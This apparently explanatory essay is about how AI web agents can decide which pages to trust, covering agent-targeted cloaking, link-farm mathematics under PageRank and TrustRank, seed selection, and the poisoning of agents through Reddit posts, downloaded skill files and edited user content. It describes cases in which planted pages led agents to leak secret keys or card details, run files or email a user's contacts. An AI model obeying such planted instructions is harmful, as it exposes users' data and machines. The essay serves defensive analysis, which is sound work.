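Zychlinski proposed a more hostile use of cloaking in 2025. An attacker's server would recognise an agent and send it a page with malicious instructions, while people and security crawlers received a harmless page at the same address. The instructions might tell the agent to finish the user's original task, so that nothing seemed wrong.

To test the idea, Zychlinski built a website that showed people documentation for programmers but told agents to prove their identity with a secret key stored on the user's machine, and gave them the command for reading it. The attack worked on the coding tool Cursor with each of the three models tested: Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zychlinski doesn't say how many times the test was run. Chen and colleagues also cite an October 2025 test by the company SPLX, in which a cloaked page deceived OpenAI's Atlas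 browser.

The attack has worked in tests, against models that are now more than a year old. Nobody appears to have documented a malicious page of this kind in use. None of the four sites that Chen and colleagues found was trying to take over an agent. Chen and colleagues also cite two scans from 2026 that found tens of thousands of pages with instructions for AI readers, most of them crude and ignored by the models tested. But each scan collected only one version of each page, so the results don't show whether other visitors received the same text.

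The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that an agent is safe, because most attackers don't put their pages on popular sites. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, identified more than a million phishing pages in 2024, according to *Characterizing Phishing Pages by JavaScript Capabilities* (2025). Chen and colleagues also sampled less popular sites, but the 2,047 usable ones all ranked among the top million. A week-old domain like E would be unlikely to appear in that list. The researchers also had no access to AI companies' addresses, so a server that sent its malicious page only to the real ChatGPT would have sent them the harmless one.

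### Fetching each page twice

An agent could check for cloaking by fetching each page twice, once under its own name and once as a browser. Chen and colleagues recommend that AI search services do this and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy. This would have caught TIME's advertisements, and it would also catch an attacker who identifies agents only by the name they declare.

Comparing the agent's copy of a page with another visitor's copy can't detect a page that is equally bad for everyone, such as a fake download page that sends the same malicious installer to all visitors. It also misses changes over time. If a blog's author linked to a good page that a new owner has since replaced, the two copies will still match because both were fetched after the change.

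Ordinary pages change between visits, so comparing two copies is not quite enough. The simplest version of Chen and colleagues' design uses a browser fetch, an agent fetch and another browser fetch. This takes three requests instead of one, and adds at least four seconds if the agent waits two seconds between requests, as the researchers did. An agent could save time by checking only the pages it intends to act on.

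False alarms are a bigger problem. Invernizzi and colleagues fetched pages under 11 different configurations, three times each, and trained a classifier to recognise cloaking. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of uncloaked pages and missed 18% of the pages labelled as cloaked, though some of those had gone offline or weren't cloaked. If one page in a thousand were cloaked, the classifier would correctly flag 82 of every 100,000 pages and wrongly flag about 900, so only about 8% of the flagged pages would be cloaked. Rejecting every flagged page would therefore discard mostly usable pages. The agent could instead ignore the text that appears only in its own copy and use the rest.

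Fetching as a browser also means giving a false name. In the tests over the university network, 61% of the refusals of AI names disappeared when the same program called itself Chrome, so an agent could use the second fetch to get around site owners' wishes. Chen and colleagues say they are not advising agents to impersonate browsers to gain access. An agent could respect refusals by fetching as a browser only after the site has accepted a fetch under its real name.

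### When the server recognises both fetches

An attacker can defeat the comparison by recognising both requests as the agent's. Suppose the agent requests E under its own name, from an IP address that its developer has published, and receives malicious installation steps. It then requests E again from the same address, identifying itself as Chrome. If the server checks only the address, it sends the malicious steps again. The copies match, and the agent may trust E more than it did before the check.

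An attacker who targets agents does not need to show ordinary users anything unusual, and can send the malicious page to every visitor that might be the agent. Search-engine spammers had less freedom. They had to show the scam to ordinary users and a different page to the search engine, so anyone who looked like an ordinary user could obtain the scam. Wang, Savage and Voelker found that more than half of a sample of 20,000 cloaked results checked whether the visitor's address belonged to Google. Their system still caught every one of these, because the sites sent its imitation of Googlebot a harmless third page, different from both the scam and the page meant for the real crawler.

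The second request should therefore come from an unrelated address, with a real browser's fingerprint. Even then, the site could link the two requests by their timing, since a week-old page may have so few visitors that two requests within a few seconds stand out. Two of the cloaking programs that Invernizzi and colleagues examined also recorded visitors' addresses and showed the version meant for crawlers to anyone who returned from the same address within 24 hours. The agent would need to wait between requests and use a new address each time, which makes the check slower and more expensive.

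The comparison can also use real people's browsers. Invernizzi and colleagues suggested that a search engine could attach to each search result a short summary of the page its crawler saw, which the user's browser could compare with the page it received. In *Cloaker Catcher*, Duan, Wang and Lee (2017) also moved detection to the user's side, arguing that existing methods could not detect cloaking by network address. An agent that runs on its developer's servers could ask the user's browser for a second copy of E. That request would have an independent address and a genuine fingerprint, but the user's machine would have to contact a suspicious site, and pages behind a login could reveal private information.

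Even if the pages match, the agent still hasn't checked the installer, because the download is a separate request and the server could send the agent a different file from the one other visitors get. If the project's documentation at A includes a checksum, a short code calculated from the genuine file's contents, the agent can calculate the checksum of its own download and compare the two before running anything.

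## How much trust can a link farm manufacture?

Even if the agent receives the same page as everyone else, an attacker may have created the links that led to it. Whoever wrote the blog at C could have written a thousand blogs and pointed them all at E. A link farm is a group of pages made to link to one another, or to a single target, to raise the target's score. The gain depends on where the score comes from. PageRank gives every page a small base amount, so each extra page in the farm raises the target's score. TrustRank starts all trust at seeds, so extra pages add almost nothing.

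### The parts of a farm

A spammer creates their own target page, which they want people to find, and many boosting pages, which exist only to link to it.

The farm also needs links from outside, which this section calls captured links. Spammers get them in several ways:

- They post comments on blogs, guest books and wikis. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, in *Web Spam Taxonomy*, give the example of a comment that praises a story and then mentions a trip to Las Vegas, with a link to a casino site.
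- They submit their sites to web directories whose editors don't check every entry.
- They buy expired domains that other sites still link to.
- They build honey pots, which are useful enough to attract honest links. Becchetti, Castillo and colleagues, in *Web Spam Detection*, point out that a spammer could copy a whole website and change only a few of its links.
- They break into respected sites. Spirin and Han, in *Survey on Web Spam Detection*, mention a website for prospective computer science students that spammers hijacked in 2006 to link to pornography.

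A spammer can add boosting pages more easily than captured links. In *Link Spam Alliances*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) assume that only time and the cost of domains and hosting limit the number of boosting pages. Spirin and Han wrote that running a farm had become dozens of times cheaper. But the spammer can't control how much score a captured link carries, because someone else runs the page it is on.

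### A thousand pages under PageRank

Suppose k boosting pages link only to the target, the target links back to all of them, and nobody outside links to the farm. Let t be the target's score and b the score of each boosting page. As before, a is the dampening factor, N is the number of pages on the web, and every page receives a base amount of (1 − a)/N. Then

b = a · t/k + (1 − a)/N

t = a · k · b + (1 − a)/N

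Putting the first equation into the second gives t = a² · t + (1 − a)(ak + 1)/N, and so

t = (ak + 1)/((1 + a)N)

With 1,000 boosting pages and a = 0.85, the target scores about 460/N. A page with no incoming links scores 0.15/N, so the farm multiplies its target's score by about 3,000. Doubling the number of boosting pages roughly doubles the score.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score. Without the links back to the boosting pages, the target would score only 128/N, because the score that reached it would go no further.

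The farm's 1,001 pages together hold a score of 1,001/N, which is what they would have if the web's total score of 1 were divided equally among all pages. The links concentrate 46% of the farm's score on the target without increasing the farm's total.

Spammers can also gain by cooperating. If two of them have 1,000 boosting pages each, they can link their targets to each other and remove the links back to the boosting pages. Each target's score then rises from 460/N to 851/N, because the targets no longer pass any score to pages that nobody needs to find.

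### The same farm when trust starts at seeds

Under TrustRank, a farm that contains no seed starts with nothing, and any trust it has must come through captured links. Let L be the trust that reaches the target directly from outside, after splitting and dampening. The equations become

b = a · t/k

t = L + a · k · b = L + a² · t

and so

t = L/(1 − a²)

The target sends a · L to the boosting pages, and they return a² · L. This cycle repeats, so the target ends up with L · (1 + a² + a⁴ + …), which is 3.6 times L at a = 0.85. The total doesn't depend on the number of boosting pages.

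| Boosting pages | Target's PageRank, with no captured links | Target's TrustRank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15/N | L |
| 1 | 1/N | 3.6 L |
| 100 | 46/N | 3.6 L |
| 1,000 | 460/N | 3.6 L |
| 1,000,000 | 459,000/N | 3.6 L |

One boosting page therefore raises the target's score as much as a million would. After adding that page, the spammer can raise the score further only by capturing more trust from outside the farm.

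With A's trust set to 1, a link in the forum thread at B carries 0.00072 on the journey from A to E. A farm that captured this link would give its target 0.0026. A link on the project's documentation page carries 0.0425, 59 times as much, and a farm that captured it would give its target 0.15. An attacker would do better to spend a month getting one link onto A than building boosting pages.

The result assumes that no page in the farm is a seed, that the target links to nothing outside the farm, and that the software ignores links from a page to itself. If the software counted self-links, the target could link only to itself and reach L/(1 − a), or 6.7 times L. The multiplier also depends on the dampening factor. With self-links ignored, it would be only 1.3 at a = 0.5.

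The most doubtful assumption is that L stays the same as the farm grows. This is reasonable if the added pages are boosting pages that nobody would want to read. But a honey pot attracts honest links, so a spammer who builds more of them may capture more trust.

Targets can also still gain by cooperating. If two targets each capture L and link only to each other, each reaches 6.7 times L. But a group's total trust can't exceed 1/(1 − a) times the trust it captured, however its members arrange their links.

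Honest sites get a similar boost, because a home page usually links to its inner pages and they link back. The factor of 3.6 is therefore a link farm's advantage over an isolated page, and its advantage over an ordinary website is much smaller.

### Farms under plain dampening

This limit depends on splitting, so plain dampening doesn't have it. If an attacker posts one link in the thread at B, the page it leads to scores 0.72. Each page linked from that page would score 0.61, whether there were a thousand of them or a million.

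An agent that accepted any page scoring above 0.5 would accept all of these pages, as well as those one link further on, which score 0.52. Dampening limits each page's score but not the number of pages that one forum post can lead to. If the agent counts how many pages agree, a single captured link could supply them all.

### Ignoring support from nearby

Search engines don't rank pages only by trust from seeds, so researchers also looked for ways to recognise farms directly. Becchetti and colleagues expected a farm's target to have many supporters a link or two away but fewer than normal at greater distances. Their Truncated PageRank leaves out paths of up to T links and gives longer paths more weight to compensate.

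If the target doesn't link back, this reduces its score to zero, because all its support comes from one link away. But the closed loop described above loses nothing. A path can go round the loop several times, so support from a neighbouring page also arrives over paths of five, seven or nine links. With T = 4, the target of a 1,000-page farm would score 541/N, more than its ordinary PageRank of 460/N.

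A second method estimates how many different pages support the target at each distance. It counts each page only once, at its shortest distance, so following a loop of links adds nothing to the count.

*Link-Based Web Spam Detection* (Becchetti and colleagues, 2007) tested both methods on two crawls of British sites. The researchers trained classifiers on more than 5,000 labelled hosts from each crawl, starting with simple link counts and PageRank, then adding one set of measurements at a time. The table gives the F-measure, where higher is better.

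| Information given to the classifier | 2002 crawl | 2006 crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Link counts and PageRank | 0.835 | 0.466 |
| The same, plus Truncated PageRank | 0.843 | 0.473 |
| The same, plus TrustRank | 0.846 | 0.595 |
| The same, plus numbers of supporters | 0.867 | 0.548 |

Truncated PageRank barely helped in either crawl. Counting supporters helped more, as one would expect if many farms contained loops. TrustRank helped most in 2006, which suggests that knowing some good sites was more useful than recognising a farm's link structure.

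Using all the measurements together, the classifier found 80.5% of the spam hosts in the 2002 crawl and 58.5% in the 2006 crawl. Differences in labelling may explain some of this drop, so it is not clear evidence that spammers had learnt to hide their farms. One researcher labelled the 2002 hosts, searched actively for spam and counted only link spam. More than 20 volunteers labelled the 2006 hosts and counted most types of spam, including pages stuffed with keywords, which link measurements may not reveal.

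### Estimating how much of a score is spam

Spam mass compares a page's PageRank with the part of it that comes from known good pages. Let p be the page's ordinary PageRank, and let p′ be its score when only known good pages receive the base amount. Then

spam mass = (p − p′)/p

Suppose a farm's boosting pages contribute 460/N to its target's PageRank, and links from known good pages contribute 40/N. The target's PageRank is then 500/N, and its spam mass is 460/500 = 0.92. A page that gets nearly all its PageRank from known good pages has a spam mass close to 0.

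Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina reported in 2005 that this method picked out about 25,000 of the 31 million sites in AltaVista's index of August 2003. Around 95% of those were targets of very large link farms. That is impressive for finding the largest farms, but it doesn't show how many smaller ones the method missed.

A high spam mass is weaker evidence against an obscure page, because a good new site that no known good page links to, even indirectly, has a spam mass of 1, just like a farm with no captured links. The method gives spammers another reason to capture links. To bring the spam mass in the example down to 0.5, the spammer would need as much score from known good pages as from the 1,000 boosting pages.

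Another method is to look for groups of pages whose combined score is nearly 1/(1 − a) times the score they receive from outside. That ratio is a sign of an alliance of farms, but Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina note that a circle of bloggers who often cite one another can have the same ratio.

### Passing distrust backwards

Anti-TrustRank, proposed in 2006, starts from known spam pages and follows links in reverse. If good pages seldom link to bad ones, a page that links to spam is probably spam too. Once a search engine has identified a farm's target, the method can find the boosting pages in one step. Metaxas also passed distrust backwards in *Using Propagation of Distrust to Find Untrustworthy Web Neighborhoods* (2009), inspired by how people treat distrust in social life.

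In its first test, Anti-TrustRank began with 40 spam pages in a crawl of 18.5 million British pages. The pages it ranked as most suspicious included more spam than the pages TrustRank ranked as least trustworthy, and using 80 or 120 starting pages improved the results. But the test counted a page as spam only if its address contained a word such as "viagra" or "casino", so it provides little evidence about spam whose address lacks such words.

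Anti-TrustRank divides a page's distrust among all the pages that link to it, so a spammer can reduce the distrust that reaches a honey pot by adding boosting pages that link to the same target. If a honey pot and 1,000 boosting pages all link to the target, the honey pot receives only 1/1,001 of the distrust that the target passes on. The extra boosting pages bring the target no more trust under TrustRank.

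Lists of bad sites also go out of date. In unmaintained blocklists of unreliable news sites, published between 2017 and 2019, Carragher and colleagues found that more than half of the domains were dead. Owners can rename a site, as the founders of YourNewsWire did in 2019 when they moved it to newspunch.com. An agent using an old list would mostly be avoiding sites that no longer exist.

An agent can still use a simple version of this idea, since it can see a page's outgoing links. If the blog at C linked to several domains on a current blocklist, the agent would have reason to doubt the blog's other links. One such link would be weak evidence, because a commenter could have posted it.

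### Link schemes behind unreliable news

In *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024), Carragher, Williams and Carley measured how much such schemes help misinformation sites, using a graph of 93.9 million domains and 1.6 billion links. They looked for services that embed hundreds of thousands of low-quality links in their pages, with little context, to raise other sites' traffic.

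When the researchers removed these services from the graph, unreliable news domains lost 10% of their PageRank and reliable ones lost 2%. Link schemes may supply more of the unreliable sites' PageRank than that 10%, because the researchers tightened their definition to avoid false alarms and so missed some schemes. But they started their search with sites that link unusually often to unreliable news, so part of the gap between 10% and 2% comes from how they chose what to remove.

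They also tested changes to rankings on a smaller graph built around the labelled news sites from their earlier study. The best change reduced predicted search traffic by 35% for unreliable sites and 11% for reliable ones. A statistical model made these predictions from commercial traffic estimates, and no search engine tried the change on real users. In the large graph, adding scores from Anti-TrustRank, an idea from 2006, improved the results.

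The services often link to sites on many unrelated subjects, because they work for many customers. An agent can notice this without a link graph. A page that links to a casino, a dentist and a political news site without explaining why probably isn't recommending any of them.

### Cheap text and answer engines

Language models have made it much easier to fill a farm with readable pages. Carragher and colleagues cite earlier research that identified the use of generative AI in search optimisation as an emerging threat. Under the formulas above, more boosting pages raise a target's PageRank but leave its TrustRank unchanged. More honey pots could raise both, because a well-written guide to installing a program might attract real links even if a model wrote it.

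Generated text can also help a spammer who has no links at all. Some searches have so few good answers that almost any relevant page ranks highly. Researchers call these gaps data voids. In an example from Carragher and colleagues, two unreliable sites ranked highly for "pope red shoes human skin" in June 2023. A spammer with thousands of generated pages can aim each one at a different gap. An agent may search for an exact error message or a little-known program, and such searches often have few competing pages.

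The same approach suits pages written for AI answer engines, which search the web and cite sources in their replies. A page that answers the exact question could be worth citing even if hardly anyone links to it. A link-based rule would give that page no extra trust, but it can protect the agent only if the agent applies the rule to search results.

### How a farm reaches an agent that ignores link scores

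Most agents don't compute anything like PageRank, but many start with a search, and search engines use links to rank pages. The engines' exact formulas are secret. Carragher and colleagues write that experts still consider PageRank's basic ideas important, and that source code leaked from the Russian search engine Yandex in 2023 reportedly included PageRank among its ranking factors. A link farm can therefore influence which pages an agent finds before the agent fetches any of them.

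Link manipulation can badly distort a ranking that has no defences against it. Castillo and Davison cite a study that ranked 100 million pages by PageRank and found that 11 of the top 20 had reached that position through it. Commercial search engines have since added many defences, so that figure doesn't describe their results today. Some of these defences count domains or network addresses instead of pages, because domains and addresses cost money. Computing Reviews' *Adversarial Information Retrieval* notes that such methods don't completely solve the problem, and a spammer with enough money can buy more of both.

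Search engines also treat a link's text as a description of the page it leads to. During the 2004 American presidential election, bloggers coordinated their links so that a search for "miserable failure" returned George W. Bush's home page first. An attacker could likewise use a program's name as the text of every link to a fake download page.

Attacking an agent may also be profitable on a much smaller scale than ordinary spam. Castillo and Davison report that a spammer in 2005 could expect about $6 per Viagra sale and needed millions of page views to make a profit. An attacker who wants an agent to run a malicious installer might profit from a single visit. That attacker can target rare searches, where a small link farm, or none at all, may be enough. Reddit posts were enough to lead agents to the invented refrigerator's website.

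Metaxas observes that people tend to confuse trust in a search engine with trust in its results, and an agent's software can make the same mistake. Suppose the user gives the agent only the program's name, and E is the top search result. If the software treats that result as a seed, E starts with a trust of 1, compared with 0.61 when the agent reached it through the blog. The pages E links to would then score 0.85 under dampening, the same as the pages the real project's documentation links to.

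## Where should trust start, and what if an attacker controls a starting point?

Attenuation reduces trust only after it leaves a seed. If the agent treats E as a seed because a search engine listed it first, no dampening factor will correct the mistake. The agent's designer therefore has to decide which pages can be seeds. An attacker who can't get a link from a seed may try to take over the seed instead.

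### Reach and importance

Gyöngyi and colleagues wanted a small set of seeds because a person had to check each one. They considered two ways of choosing which pages to check.

Inverse PageRank helps find pages from which trust can spread widely. It is PageRank calculated with every link reversed, so a page scores well if it links to many pages that link to many pages. On the seven-page web, page 2 scores 0.13, page 4 scores 0.10, page 5 scores 0.09, and no other page scores more than 0.08. The expert in the TrustRank example therefore checked these three pages, one of which, page 5, is spam.

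The alternative is to check the pages with the highest ordinary PageRank. Important pages tend to link to other important pages, so trust from these seeds reaches fewer pages, but those pages are the ones people are most likely to see in search results. In tests on artificial webs, inverse PageRank chose slightly more useful seeds, and the researchers used it for their main experiment.

A seed with wide reach may be unsafe, since authors tend to take less care over each link when a page has hundreds. Reach is also easy to fake, because it depends on outgoing links, which the page's owner controls. High PageRank is harder to fake because it requires incoming links, but link farms can supply those.

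### From 25,000 candidates to 178 seeds

Gyöngyi and colleagues ranked AltaVista's sites by inverse PageRank and examined the top 25,000. Many of the highest-ranked sites were spam. Spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a large human-edited catalogue of websites, either to raise their scores as hubs or to build honey pots. The copies had so many outgoing links that inverse PageRank placed them near the top.

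The researchers removed every site that none of the major web directories listed, which left about 7,900. They sampled the removed sites and found very few reputable ones. They examined the top 1,250 remaining sites by hand and kept 178 as seeds. Each seed had to be free of spam and have its content controlled by an identifiable authority, such as a government body, a university or a company. The researchers expected sites backed by a real institution to stay good for longer.

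The spammers were trying to look like good hubs, and inverse PageRank gives high scores to much the same kind of page. They can't have been aiming to become TrustRank seeds, because nobody had published the algorithm yet, but they had still occupied the first places that a seed selector would search. Human judgement kept them out, first that of the directories' editors and then that of the researchers.

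### Larger seed sets

A set of 178 seeds can't cover every subject well. In their experiment on Swiss sites, Wu and colleagues took 20,005 seed sites from their topic directory, far too many to check by hand. The search engine that supplied the data had already labelled 95 of the directory's sites as spam, or about one in 200. Wu and colleagues suggest that an editor may not recognise spam, or may list a spam page anyway because its content is useful. A spammer may also take over a listed domain after it expires.

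Neither of the two automatic filters tested for removing bad seeds was a good substitute for checking the seeds. Keeping only seeds with a high PageRank made the results worse, leaving 54 spam sites in the top ten groups instead of 42. Keeping the half of each topic's seeds with the highest trust scores left the number at 42, although it pushed spam slightly further down the ranking overall.

*Larger is Better* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) went further and used every .gov and .edu site in a crawl of 13.3 million mostly Chinese pages as seeds. Spam sites fell further in the ranking than with a small, carefully chosen set, and good sites did about equally well with both. Seeds from small sets also took most of the top ranks, because TrustRank adds to each seed's score in every round. About 96 of the top 100 sites were seeds when the set had 100 seeds, compared with only 15 when it had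 3,200.

Crowding is a problem for a search engine, which has to rank the whole web, but it does an agent little harm. A bigger concern for an agent is who can write on its seeds. Only eligible institutions can register .edu domains, but many universities let students publish pages on theirs.

### Where an agent starts

In practice, agents start from addresses the user gives them, search results, a list of approved domains, or sites that the model already rates as reputable, rather than choosing seeds by inverse PageRank.

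| Starting point | Reason to trust it | How an attacker can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Address from the user | The user chose it | Send the user a link to a convincing imitation |
| Search result | The search engine ranked it highly | Build a link farm, fill a data void, or post on a page that already ranks well |
| Approved domain | A developer or employer vetted it | Publish something on the domain, or buy it if it lapses |
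| Model's memory | The training data described it favourably | Spread praise that may enter the training data, or take over the site later |

An address from the user shows what the user wants the agent to read, but not that the user has checked it. The model's memory is probably the weakest of the four starting points. It stops at the end of training, so it can't include a domain sale from last month. GPT-5-mini also did poorly at rating news domains by name.

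Agents that keep files between tasks can also acquire a new starting point without the user noticing. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, describes a post that invited agents to try a new "skill", a file of instructions. The post included a command that downloaded the file from an outside server into the folder where the agent's software keeps its skills. An agent that ran the command could then follow a stranger's instructions in later tasks, when the post was no longer in its context.

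### Posts on reputable platforms

An approved list is likely to include some sites where anybody can post. Li and colleagues, mostly at Columbia University, started their attack on one such site, Reddit. They wrote posts that told agents to complete the user's request on another website and linked to it. The harmful instructions were on that website, so Reddit's moderators had less reason to remove the posts.

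They measured success on Computer Use, an agent that Anthropic released in October 2024. Each trial began with the agent already on the Reddit post.

| What the website asked for | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| The user's credit card number and address | 10 of 10 |
| Download and run a file described as a VPN client | 10 of 10 |
| Email the user's contacts to ask for money or card details | 10 of 10 |
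| Card number and address, with the link given to the agent directly | 0 of 10 |

The researchers deliberately made the download site look suspicious, but the agent still ran the file. The simplest posts worked best, with no pictures and hardly any explanation of why the agent should visit the site.

Li and colleagues conclude that the attack depends on the agent's trust in established platforms. The difference between 10 of 10 and 0 of 10 is too large to be chance, but trust in Reddit is not the only possible cause. The agent that came through Reddit had also read an instruction to complete the request on the website, while the agent that received the link directly apparently had not. Putting the same post on an unknown blog would have separated the effect of the platform from that of the words. The trials also don't measure how often an agent would encounter such a post in ordinary use.

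Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on agents from 2026. Promptfoo, which makes testing tools for AI software, lists no independent reproduction in its catalogue of attacks. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports a different test, in which an agent running GPT-5.2 encountered malicious text in web pages or elsewhere in its environment while doing a harmless task. The attacks succeeded 24.8% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 9.1% for posting spam to 40% for leaking data. Those rates are lower than Li and colleagues' 100%, but the tasks and attacks were different, so the gap doesn't show how much agents have improved. Models newer than GPT-5.2 are also now in use.

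*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) is a closer follow-up that examines the claims agents accept rather than the actions they take. The study tested three open-source agents that run many searches and write reports with citations, using 176 questions on 11 topics such as antivirus software and restaurants. Between 17% and 23% of the addresses the agents retrieved were on platforms such as Reddit, YouTube and Facebook. The same pages kept coming up for different questions on the same topic, so an attacker could pick a page in advance without knowing what a user would ask.

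For each topic, the researchers chose the user-written page that an agent retrieved most often and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business. They changed only the copy that reached the agent. The altered page reached the agents in 57% to 76% of runs. When it did, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the invented name. Overall, one altered page caused 22% to 37% of reports to mention it.

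All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may be harder to mislead. The researchers couldn't test commercial systems without posting false claims on the live web, so they counted citations instead. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's Deep Research. So a system can almost entirely avoid citing such pages, although it may still read them.

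People already seem to be trying this outside the laboratory. After a draft of the paper appeared, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements reported similar attacks and changed their rules. The researchers then tested 460 questions adapted from such communities. With one altered source, the agent's reports mentioned a nonexistent supplement in 10% of cases.

Blocking eight user-written platforms stopped the attack and only slightly lowered an automatic quality score, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues warn that this score is not very sensitive to the choice of sources. Blocking the platforms also removes honest advice from people with direct experience, which may be the best evidence on how to cancel a subscription or fix a rare error.

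### Guests on a trusted site

Outsiders can also pay for a place on a reputable site. A newspaper might host another company's voucher or product-review pages, which benefit from the newspaper's search ranking. Google calls this site reputation abuse if the purpose is to exploit the host's ranking, and introduced a policy against it in March 2024.

Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) extended the rule to cases where the host helps to produce or supervise the pages, because Google had concluded that such involvement doesn't change who the content really comes from. A host can usually comply by moving the pages to a new domain with no reputation, but not by moving them to another folder or subdomain of the same site. The old site shouldn't redirect visitors to the new domain, and any links to it should carry the "nofollow" label, because otherwise the host could continue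 to pass on its reputation.

Publishers objected that sponsored sections and product reviews with paid links are a normal source of income, according to *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that regulates the largest online platforms. The investigation concerned the demotion of publishers that host content from commercial partners, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*. A company that breaches the act can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

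Google partly gave way in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), which announced that, from 30 August 2026, penalties imposed by its reviewers would no longer affect results for people searching in the European Economic Area. Google may instead separate the section from the rest of the site, so that over time the section ranks independently. InternetUA's *Google пішла на поступки ЄС через політику боротьби зі спамом* (2026) reports that the Commission welcomed the change and will monitor how Google applies it. An agent that starts from search results may now find different pages depending on whether it searches from Paris or New York.

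When a newspaper hosts a voucher page that another company wrote, an agent should judge that page separately rather than trust the whole site less. The newspaper's record of accurate reporting is little evidence about the page, and hosting the page doesn't make the reporting any worse. Separating the two is not always easy, because the search result shows the newspaper's domain and the page may not make clear who wrote it.

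### Free hosting and abandoned names

An attacker who uses free hosting doesn't need the host's agreement. Phishers open accounts whose addresses end in a well-known company's domain, such as Microsoft's windows.net. Strutt and Piscitello (2026), in *Phishing Landscape 2026*, write that businesses often trust these domains and every address under them. Phishing from free hosting accounts fell between their 2024 and 2025 studies, mainly because it declined on Google's Blogspot, but grew again in the 2026 study as phishers turned to other services. Some hosts offer AI tools that can produce a near copy of a company's login page.

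If an agent's developer approves windows.net because Microsoft is reputable, every page that a Microsoft customer hosts there also becomes a trusted starting point. The developer should approve only the addresses that Microsoft itself publishes, and treat each customer's subdomain as a separate site.

A lapsed domain creates the opposite problem, because the address stays the same while the owner changes. Wu and colleagues name this as one way spam can enter a seed set, though they didn't count how many of their 95 spam sites got in that way. Because the list approves addresses, whoever buys the domain also gets its approval. The software could compare the domain's registration date with the approval date. If the registration is more recent, the old one must have lapsed and the approval should end. This check would miss a domain sold before it lapsed, since a sale usually leaves the original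 registration date in place.

Abandoned subdomains are harder to notice. Suppose a company points help.example.com to an account with a hosting service, then closes the account without deleting the setting that sends visitors there. If the hosting service lets someone else claim the same account name, that person can publish anything at help.example.com. The company still owns example.com, and the registration date hasn't changed. An agent can reduce this risk by approving the exact host it needs, such as docs.example.com, instead of everything under example.com.

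### Domain, page, author or version

In all these cases, the agent trusts something larger than the part it has good reason to trust. Browsers separate sites by origin, the combination of protocol, host name and port number, so that one site's scripts can't read another site's data. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) considers how to apply this idea to agents. Its test pages include imitations of Reddit threads and GitHub issues, where the original post and strangers' replies are on the same page. Separation by origin can't distinguish a maintainer's words from a stranger's on such a page.

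A page is too large a unit to trust as a whole, for the same reason. In a further test by Zhang and colleagues, the false text made up at most 4% of what the agent retrieved, but reports still mentioned the invented name in 30% to 53% of the runs where that text reached the agent. The researchers say this happened mainly because none of the three agents filtered the content within a page. Once an agent had accepted a Reddit thread, every comment in it could influence the report.

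Sometimes it is most useful to judge trust by author. Zhang and colleagues mention one Chinese Wikipedia editor whose hundreds of false articles about Russian history went undiscovered for more than a decade. After finding one false article, a reader who judged the editor rather than just that page would have had reason to doubt all the others.

The forum thread at B shows what each choice would mean for the agent. The project's maintainers linked to it, presumably because they found an answer there useful.

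| What the agent trusts | What this includes at B | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Every thread on the forum | An attacker starts a new thread |
| Page | Every post in this thread | An attacker adds a reply |
| Author | Posts by people the maintainers had reason to trust | An attacker steals or buys an account |
| Version | The thread as it was when the maintainers linked to it | The agent misses later corrections |

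In the two-state model, every link on the forum had the same g of 0.7, which made the blog at C good with probability 0.69. Suppose instead that 10 of B's 50 links come from the maintainers, with g = 0.98, and the other 40 from strangers, with g = 0.63. The average g is still 0.7, but if the agent takes the author into account, the probability that the blog is good is 0.62 when a stranger posted the link and 0.96 when a maintainer did. A single score for the whole page is therefore too high for the strangers' links and far too low for the maintainers'.

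The agent should therefore assign trust to individual posts where it can. Most forums show who wrote each post and when. A's maintainers could have read any post that was there when they added their link, but not replies posted since. If a fetch tool strips out names and dates, the agent can't tell these posts apart and should treat every link on the page as a stranger's.

### One bad seed among ten or a thousand

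Even careful selection will let in some bad seeds. The damage each one does depends on whether the seeds share a fixed amount of trust or each receive full trust.

TrustRank divides a total of 1 equally among its seeds. Suppose an attacker controls one of S seeds and links it only to a target page, which links back. No trust leaves the pair, so together they hold 1/S of all the trust, and the target's score is

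a/((1 + a) · S) = 0.46/S

with a = 0.85. For comparison, suppose every honest seed has 20 links, including one to the same honest page, and no incoming links.

| | 10 seeds | 1,000 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all trust held by the attacker's pair | 10% | 0.1% |
| Score of the attacker's target | 0.046 | 0.00046 |
| Score of the page that all honest seeds link to | 0.0057 | 0.0064 |

If an attacker controls one of ten seeds, the attacker's target scores eight times as much as the page that all nine honest seeds recommend. With a thousand seeds, the honest page scores about 14 times as much as the target.

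A larger set will usually also contain more bad seeds. If one seed in 200 is bad, as in the Swiss directory, a random set of ten has about a 5% chance of containing any. A set of a thousand will contain about five on average, and almost certainly at least one. If trust is divided equally among the seeds, an average of about 0.5% of it starts at bad seeds in both cases, but the small set has a small risk of a serious error, while the large set will almost certainly have minor ones, typically several. People can also check ten seeds much more thoroughly than a thousand, which would make the smaller set safer than these figures suggest.

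If every seed has full trust, a bad seed scores 1 whether there are ten seeds or a thousand, and under dampening every page it links to gets 0.85. Each additional bad seed gives attackers another place to start from. Approved lists normally work this way, because adding a domain doesn't reduce trust in the others. The advice of Jiang and colleagues that larger seed sets are better therefore doesn't apply to approved lists, which should include only the domains the agent needs.

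Dividing the trust among many seeds wouldn't help much either, since an agent seldom uses many seeds for one task. On the path from A to E, it uses only A. If an attacker took over the documentation at A, the agent would read the wrong installation steps, however many other seeds were still safe.

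## Can any rule withstand an attacker who knows it?

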